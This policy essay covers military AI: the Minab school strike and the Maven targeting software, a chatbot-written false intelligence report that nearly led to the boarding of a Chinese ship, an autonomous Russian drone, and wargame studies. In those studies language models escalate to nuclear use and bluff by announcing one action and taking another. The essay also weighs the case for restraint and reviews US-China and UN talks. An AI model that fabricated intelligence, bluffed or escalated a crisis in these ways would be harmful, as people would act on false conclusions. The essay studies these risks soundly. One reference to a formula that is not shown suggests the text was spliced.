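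Such errors can happen without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Planners looking for a Yugoslav arms agency had marked the wrong building, and the databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. In March 2026 officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the Minab mistake, which they blamed on human error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists.

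In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had also found staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, and that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that the software was not performing.

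The evidence that there were too many targets to check is weaker. In one eight-hour shift, 125 people could check 1,000 targets at an hour per target, and a large command could arrange that before a planned attack. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would have looked again at fixed targets in the last day or two before the strike. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command used it here.

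The school became a target because of bad data, and people may have missed the error because they trusted Maven too much. The second explanation rests on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished inquiry, and Erfan's headline goes well beyond it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person working from the same outdated record would have had little reason to reject the target.

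### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring, during the war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report written with AI, according to four anonymous sources cited by CNN (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar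 format apparently made it look like any other report.

Commanders believed the report and began planning to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

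CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. It is also not known what made the officials look again, which matters because their doing so is reassuring only if it was a routine check rather than a lucky suspicion.

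One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", though a bloodless boarding would more likely have led to a serious diplomatic dispute. Still, Chinese sailors might have resisted, and the two governments have few dependable ways to calm such a crisis.

American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993 without AI. Washington accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the sources.

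CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before the ship incident and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Without such a standard, whether the next error is caught will depend on which unit receives the report.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July, debris from a small Russian drone that crashed into a wall killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine counts them as the first civilians to die in an attack by a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system.

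By the Ukrainian account, operators directed the drone towards a particular place, and its software then chose the final target with nobody steering it. People have described the drone as out of its operators' control, which is true only in that sense. Ukrainian investigators do not allege that it escaped or acted against instructions. If their account is right, it was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition and most others.

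The evidence comes from the wreckage, where investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Such code can reveal what objects a program looks for, but it is weaker evidence of what the program did in the drone's last seconds. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Russian weapons that alarm its allies. Still, several kinds of specialist examined the remains, and the *New York Times* found their account credible enough to report in detail.

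Even if the software chose the target, it may not have made a mistake. Russian operators may have wanted to hit a petrol station, and Russian pilots have killed many Ukrainian civilians with drones they steered by hand. Autonomy makes such attacks harder to stop, because jamming the radio link no longer disables the drone. Autonomy also requires little computing power. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the drone's computer in Russia, but resellers do. Export controls on the most advanced chips therefore do little to prevent weapons like this one.

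### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Keating thinks people who find this comforting are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile attack to be false. But Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not come from the computer. He thought a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles the computer reported, and he knew the warning system was new.

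The commanders who sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship seem to have had no such independent information. People were involved at every stage, from the analyst to the boarding team, and each relied on the chatbot's conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of the same problem with nuclear weapons. A president might keep sole authority to launch and still decide with false confidence, because AI had shaped the information from sensors and intelligence agencies.

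Human approval can also fail for lack of time. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, which left them little control.

Commanders could test whether their reviewers really check targets by planting known errors in target lists during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. The test would measure c in the formula above, which matters more than whether a human gave approval.

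### Language models in simulated crises

Incidents are too few to show how AI advice would affect a crisis between nuclear powers, so researchers run simulations. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), eight copies of a language model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models that companies have long since replaced: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases countries used nuclear weapons.

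That study had no human players to compare with the models. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional US–China crisis and gave the same crisis to language models. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, which suggests that such models may be unreliable for predicting a real opponent.

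The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) asked seven models for recommendations in 400 scenarios written by experts. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models were significantly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If that pattern persists in newer models, American and Chinese commanders could get different advice from the same software about the same crisis.

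*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) reports on 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model could bluff by announcing one action and taking another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to surrender or give in to its opponent's main demands. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no time limit but much more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline. Deadlines can therefore change the advice a model gives as well as limit the time available to check it.

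Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that such tendencies are easy to correct. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' design with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their result also means that the findings depend heavily on how researchers set up the game, and an official who wanted hawkish advice could presumably get it with equally small changes.

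Simulations cannot show how likely a war is. In most of these games the model governs alone, without generals, allies or voters, and no government has announced plans to give a model that authority. No one is really killed, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction, where crises usually get worse. Payne's 95 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of what would happen if a president consulted a chatbot. The studies are better evidence that models differ from one another and react strongly to wording and deadlines, so testing a model in calm conditions is a poor way to predict its advice in a crisis.

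### The case that AI can reduce errors

People make terrible mistakes in war without AI, sometimes despite correct data from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. The passengers might have survived if the crew had relied more on the computers.

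Albergotti also argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike. An internet search would have found the school, which was in Iranian business listings, and software that compares satellite images could have spotted its new walls and separate entrance. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that programs should automatically compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. A program can repeat a check like this for every target on a list, which would tire a person.

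This is a good argument for using AI to look for reasons not to strike. The armed forces could have used it that way before February, since the image software already existed. Feldstein says they deploy such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and software cannot quickly replace the people who left.

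Evidence on accuracy is scarce and mixed. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks in images about 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's score fell below 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has since improved a great deal, so those figures probably understate its current accuracy. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. But other drivers do not usually try to fool a car's cameras, and regulators collect crash reports. The Pentagon has published no comparison of how often strikes planned with and without Maven hit the wrong people.

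## The arguments for and against restraint

Restraint in military AI means that a state gives up, limits or delays a use of AI, either alone or by agreement with others. Few people want either to stop all military AI or to remove every limit on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has campaigned for years for a treaty against autonomous weapons. But in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell (2022) accepts that AI could help armies detect surprise attacks, and he does not object to guns that shoot down missiles. Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the US Army War College want the United States to lead in AI that makes lethal decisions by itself, though in *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024) also want arms control to keep unsafe versions from spreading. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a state should hold back from particular uses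 when its rival might not.

### Whether China would reciprocate

Hill and Gerras give three reasons to expect China and Russia to push ahead with military AI. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, and machines could make up for missing recruits. Authoritarian governments have to worry about coups, and relying on machines could reduce that risk. Both governments also fear an American lead.

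The population argument is weak for China, because the PLA has about two million members and can draw on more than 800 million people of working age. The fear of disloyalty could push China toward automation or away from it, because a party that insists on control may also distrust software it cannot predict. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington often expect China to automate more readily because it does not trust its people, but that the Chinese officers he meets are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it. But officers talking to an American expert have reason to sound responsible, and Scharre worries that the PLA might field unreliable systems because it feels behind or because Xi has ordered it to. Fear of the United States is probably the strongest motive, and it is also the one that American restraint could reduce.

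The pessimists have better historical evidence. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a germ weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. It mostly kept the missile treaties of the same period, which the United States could check by satellite. This is a serious problem for any limit on software, because a rival may well cheat where nobody can see.

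### Parity and leadership

Some opponents of restraint argue that deterrence requires parity, because an enemy with autonomous weapons would be more likely to attack a force without them if it knew it would win. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They also think that the United States needs such weapons to negotiate about them, since there is "no seat at the arms control table without arms".

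The 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles supports the opponents of restraint, because Moscow agreed to it only after the United States had put missiles of its own in Europe. Biological weapons are a counterexample. Scientists had warned the White House that these weapons would become cheap and widespread, and in 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for Moscow. The United States was still able to help negotiate the convention that banned them. The Soviet Union cheated on the convention, but the United States could have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A state needs some way to deter an attack, but it does not have to be the same kind of weapon the attacker uses.

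Kendall may also overrate machines. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems and that large numbers of people will still matter in the next major war. The war in Ukraine supports both views, since drones do much of the killing there but commanders still need infantry to hold ground.

A related argument is that democracies should lead so that the countries with the strictest tests and legal reviews set the standards for everyone. This works only if the leader keeps its standards while it races, and Hegseth's January strategy listed testing as a possible obstacle. The lead would also have to last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Scharre thinks a lead of six to twelve months means nothing to armed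 forces that are at least five years behind the companies in adopting AI.

### The record of earlier bans

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined dozens of attempts to restrict weapons. They argue that a weapon's military value matters most, but that states sometimes give up useful weapons. Most armies have done without poison gas, for example, even though it forces the enemy to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and aim. Another of their cases is the crossbow, which is often cited by people who think bans on useful weapons always fail. Popes condemned its use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but armies all over Europe had it by the end of the twelfth century.

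The table combines their findings with some later events.

| Weapon or practice | Limit | What happened | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Bans on gas shells (1899), use (1925) and possession (1993) | Germany evaded the first ban by releasing gas from canisters. The later bans have mostly held, with exceptions such as Iraq and Syria | Simple rule; fear of retaliation |
| Biological weapons | Ban on possession (1972) | The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale | Old taboo on poison, but no inspections |
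| Permanently blinding lasers | Ban on use (1995) | Has held so far | Narrow rule; armies may still dazzle people temporarily |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Ban on use and possession (1997) | About 160 states belong, but not the United States, Russia or China. Five European states have left | Strong public campaign, but fear of Russia made mines seem useful again |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Duty to get crews to safety first (1930s) | Collapsed in the Second World War | Submarines could not comply without exposing themselves |
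| Bombing of cities | Informal restraint between Britain and Germany | Collapsed in 1940 | Bombers missed their targets; reprisals followed |

Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans tend to outlast rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances but not others. Complicated rules can work in peacetime between two countries, as the American and Soviet missile treaties did. Countries hold back largely because they fear retaliation, and whether a rule is legally binding makes little difference. Germany used gas in the Second World War only against people who could not retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation also kept Hitler from bombing British cities at first, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake one night and Britain bombed back. An error by a targeting program could end this kind of restraint in the same way.

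Autonomous weapons meet few of the conditions for a lasting ban. They are useful, many countries can build them, and outsiders cannot see their software. A ban on AI would also be much vaguer than a ban on gas. Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing limits on features that inspectors can see. For example, states could ban all small armed drones, not only those that use AI. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whatever the warhead. But the proposal dates from 2022, and Russia and Ukraine now depend on small armed drones, most of which people steer by hand. Their generals would be very unlikely to give these up to prevent a danger that comes from AI software.

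Russell describes a narrower idea from a 2019 meeting of supporters and opponents of a ban. States would set a minimum size and explosive charge for autonomous weapons, which would rule out tiny drones made to kill people but allow autonomous tanks, submarines and aircraft. An 1868 declaration against exploding bullets similarly set a minimum weight of 400 grams, which armies still roughly observe. Russell considers the idea better than nothing, but he fears that it would make it acceptable for machines to decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

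Scharre calls a complete ban on autonomous weapons "not realistic", since no major military power supports one, but would explore a ban on those that target people. Humans may not be able to approve each attack on radars or ships in time, particularly when the enemy is jamming radio links, but people on foot move slowly enough for a human to stay in control. A tank crew can also escape an anti-tank weapon by abandoning the tank, but people have no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people, because "you can't stop being a person". Scharre concedes that jamming in Ukraine gives armies a reason to want autonomous weapons against infantry too. The ban would be clearer than most, but compliance would be hard to check because a program that recognises trucks could learn to recognise people.

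A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons fits the record better. The rule is simple and concerns few states, and a state would gain little by breaking it unless that state feared losing its weapons in a first strike. But outsiders could not tell whether a state was complying.

### Sparing soldiers and civilians

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that morality favors using them. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, and a co-author argue that such weapons will allow more accurate attacks, so a ban would prevent the development of tools that save civilians. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* compares an old mine, which kills whoever sets it off, with a smart one that tries to tell combatants from others. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, makes the same point, saying there is no moral high ground in a mine that cannot tell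 a school bus from a tank. His company sells autonomous weapons, so he profits if governments agree with him. The comparison with old mines is sound, but a smart mine looks less humane when compared with no mine, or with a weapon that a careful person controls.

Russell replies that he doubts battles between robots would spare people, because he thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. If machines could settle a war, he writes, so could a game of tiddlywinks. He also points out that the claim about accuracy assumes armies would use autonomous weapons the way they now use piloted drones. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each attack but armies make three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths rise by half.

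*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than ordinary ones. It argues that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will find it easier to start wars. That seems likely for a strong country attacking a weak one. But risking fewer soldiers also helps a country that is short of them to defend itself, as Ukraine has found, and may deter an attack.

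### Cheap weapons that kill at scale

Russell thinks the main danger is that one person could launch as many autonomous weapons as he could buy, because they need no operators. He imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that kills at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and their software could pick out targets such as all the men in a city or all the members of an ethnic group. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which such drones murder politicians and students.

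Scharre replied that the film rested on four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks (Mind Matters, 2018). He considered these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Russell and three co-authors answered in January 2018, in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces at length. They pointed to the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people and already in mass production. They calculated that Islamic State could have bought millions of cheap drones on a black market with its 2015 budget of about $2 billion. On defences, they noted that British countermeasures stopped no more than 1.5 per cent of German bombers at the end of the Blitz.

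The Blitz is a selective example. In the last weeks of Germany's main flying-bomb campaign in 1944, British guns with radar and new fuses shot down most of the bombs Germany launched, which, like drones, had no pilots. But even a defence that stopped 99 per cent of 100,000 drones would let a thousand through. Tiny drones have short ranges, though, so an attacker would first have to bring them close to the city.

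Events since 2018 have favoured Russell on whether attack drones would be mass-produced and Scharre on how they would be used. Armies now buy them by the hundred thousand, but to fight other armies, and there is no public record of anyone using an autonomous swarm for mass murder. Scharre now warns, however, that cheap drones and AI make small armed groups more dangerous.

In an interview with Crowder (2017), Russell argued that a treaty could still help, as it has with chemical weapons. Chemical weapons are easy to make, but the ban prevents anyone from mass-producing them. The comparison has weakened because drone parts are ordinary consumer goods and few large armies would now agree to give up drones.

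### Who answers for a wrongful death

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made the best-known argument about accountability in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. He argued that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each wrongful death. If a truly autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, its programmers can say they warned that it was unpredictable, and the commander can say the machine chose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons because nobody could be held responsible for these deaths.

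The usual reply is that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is to blame for taking the risk. Russell reports that defenders of these weapons see no gap between criminal intent and criminal negligence. The law only partly supports them, because war crimes at the International Criminal Court generally require intent and knowledge, and military codes can punish carelessness only if the officer's own government brings the case. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) concludes that the law on responsibility has not caught up with these weapons.

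Sparrow's argument applies less well to present weapons than to future ones, as he seems to accept. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubts that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the petrol station and fired the drone towards it. He finds it hard to worry much about anti-tank mines that choose when to explode. The accountability problem grows as weapons search wider areas for longer and select from more kinds of target. But a human decision does not guarantee accountability, as the aftermath of the Minab school strike shows.

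### Speed and accidental war

Scharre worries most that armed forces will race each other to react faster until no human can follow the fighting. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Soldiers told to defend themselves without starting a war will work out what that means as events unfold, but Scharre is not confident that software would.

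On the other side, software that reads warning data quickly could give leaders more time to think. Scharre accepts this argument for nuclear early warning. He also doubts that a collision between two drones near Taiwan would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, colleagues of Hill and Gerras at the War College, are more worried. Drawing on many wargames, they warn in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that machines can rush commanders into decisions that are efficient in battle but strategically disastrous.

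Scharre's remedy is the "human circuit breaker", a limit built into an autonomous system that stops it at a certain point until a person acts to let it continue. Each side can build these limits into its own weapons, whatever the enemy does. However, an enemy who learned where the limit was could attack during the pause, and a ship's crew could not accept a pause while under missile attack. Circuit breakers therefore suit attacks better than last-second defence. For instance, a drone swarm might need new approval after its first ten targets or before it crossed a border.

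### Whether talk of a race creates one

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that claims that China was sprinting towards superhuman AI went well beyond the evidence, and that acting on them could produce the race they describe. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. A Chinese official who read this recommendation would have good reason to advise his government to hurry, and officials in Washington would then see his advice as proof that the commission had been right.

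Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still deployed about a thousand, and the Soviet Union later built even more. The Cuban missile crisis also persuaded Soviet leaders that they needed more weapons, so talk was not the only cause of the buildup.

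Abiri, by contrast, grants that the rivalry is real and asks whether dropping safety rules helps a country to win. It would help only if a lead lasted, if rules slowed developers down a great deal, and if going faster made the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and thinks that the belief in dropping rules survives because it suits companies that want less oversight. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But his point about short-lived leads can also be used against him, because if China is only a few months behind, a delay of a few months could erase the United States' whole lead.

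The claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is more convincing for superhuman AI than for military AI. The PLA has pursued intelligentised warfare for years and already has drones, regardless of what is said in Washington. American officials who ignored this would underestimate China's military capabilities. But talk of a race can still make each government more certain that the other would never accept a limit, so that neither proposes one.

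### Competing while refusing some uses

A middle view is that a state can compete hard in military AI and still refuse particular uses. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that "ban or bust" thinking hides how much governments might agree on. The obvious objection is that a rival that refused no uses would win.

Whether restraint would put the United States at a disadvantage in a war with China depends on what the AI is used for. The country would lose nothing in such a war by refusing mass surveillance of its own citizens. It would lose little by refusing to let software launch nuclear weapons, as long as enough of them would survive a first strike. Without automatic missile defence, it could lose a ship within seconds, so nobody proposes giving that up. Autonomous attacks on infantry are harder to judge. An army that kept humans in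 control would lose some drones to jamming that autonomous drones would survive, though it might make up for this with artillery, better radios or drones on fibre-optic cables.

Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons held even though the Soviet Union kept its own, because the United States had other means of deterrence and continued its research on defences. A similar policy for AI would mean giving up autonomous weapons while studying them closely enough to defeat them. But such research looks much like preparation to build them, so a rival may not believe the restraint is real.

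Countries can also abandon restraint under pressure. The United States had accepted the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it ordered its submarines to ignore that rule in the war against Japan. A promise not to use a weapon is most likely to last if breaking it would bring little advantage even in a desperate war.

### Differences of value and questions of fact

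Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls machines with the power to take lives "morally repugnant", and no evidence about their accuracy would resolve that objection. People also differ on how much risk their own soldiers should accept to protect foreign civilians. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* contrasts realists, who think security comes from military power, with those who think it depends on respect for law.

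Evidence could in principle settle other questions:

- Would China match American restraint that it could check, and would it exploit restraint that it could not?
- Would a force that keeps humans in control of attacks lose to one that does not, and in which kinds of battle?
- Do autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians per attack, and would armies that had them attack more often?
- Can defences stop very large numbers of cheap drones at a price that governments can afford?
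- Could a terrorist group obtain thousands of autonomous drones and coordinate them?
- Can inspectors detect a forbidden use of software without learning how to defeat the weapon?
- Do automated forces escalate a crisis more often than human ones, and would circuit breakers stop them in time?
- How much of China's build-up is a response to what Americans say and do?

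## What governments have agreed and where talks have failed

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI. Between November 2024 and November 2026 their leaders agreed on a series of talks, some new emergency channels and a few sentences about human control. Efforts at the United Nations to regulate autonomous weapons began earlier and involve far more countries, but a conference in November 2026 ended without a decision to negotiate binding rules.

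### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House summary, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. China's summary included the same points, which makes this the best-confirmed statement the two countries have made about military AI. However, neither president signed anything, and neither summary defined human control.

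The promise required little change from either country. American policy since 2022 had already required a human in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and there was no public sign that China planned to hand that decision to software. The promise clearly rules out a system that launches a missile without a person's order, but it still allows a president to order a launch because an AI system misread radar data. Officials in either country can still cite the promise when arguing against automating part of the nuclear forces.

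### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials had held only one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before President Trump visited Beijing two years later. China's Foreign Ministry then confirmed that the leaders had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders also planned a Board of Trade, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that it seemed to be for "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude AI and military technology.

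Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. Under that item, the two sides would set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

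The White House's list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains the same two items but uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing's list still uses "AI", and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording.

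The difference could matter for incidents like the false chatbot report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, because that chatbot was not a "superintelligence" in the usual sense. The episode looks like a natural case for the channel, but Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They already had a telephone link, set up in 2008, and two memoranda from 2014 on announcing major military activities and on safe behaviour at sea and in the air. These did not help much in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Pacific Forum (2024), a research institute in Hawaii,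 found that by spring 2023 the two countries had almost no active channels except meetings between their most senior officials. By late 2024 they had more than 20 dialogues. Channels tend to close when relations are worst, which is when an accident would be most dangerous.

Regular contact at lower levels might last longer. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both governments promised to hold the talks and open the channel, but neither promised to report an incident, answer a call within a set time or give up any weapon.

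### What was said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him describing it in ways that differ in meaning. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

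If the understanding covers any military decision, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles in automatic mode would violate it. If it covers only the launch of major operations, the gun would be allowed, and so would a swarm of autonomous drones, as long as an officer had ordered the attack. Since armed forces normally start major operations only when ordered to, this second interpretation would prohibit almost nothing that either country does now. The word "involved" is also weak, because it could describe an officer who approves a target after looking at it for a few seconds.

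Beijing has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese report of the meeting, Xi urges the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

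China has only partly confirmed earlier American claims of this kind. After the May summit, the White House said the two presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own. Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. By September, Beijing's list of results included a milder sentence about Iran but nothing about North Korea. Bessent may therefore have described something that China will later put in writing, or something that Xi never accepted in those terms. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

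An informal understanding suits the American side. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### How consensus works at the UN

The main UN forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from 1980 with 128 member states. Its rules about weapons are mostly in five protocols on particular types, such as blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

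CCW members decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes unless a member formally objects. One country can therefore stop a text that the other 127 want. It can also stop a meeting from starting, as Russia did in November 2026 when it blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference in Geneva.

A state could protect its own weapons without this veto by declining to join a new protocol. But it might still worry about rules that others write. Allies might refuse to host weapons they had banned, and a treaty can stigmatize a weapon even in countries that have not joined it. Defenders of consensus reply that rules without the main military powers would do little, and that those powers will take part only if nobody can outvote them.

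CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. That deadline made the November conference the obvious moment to start negotiating.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

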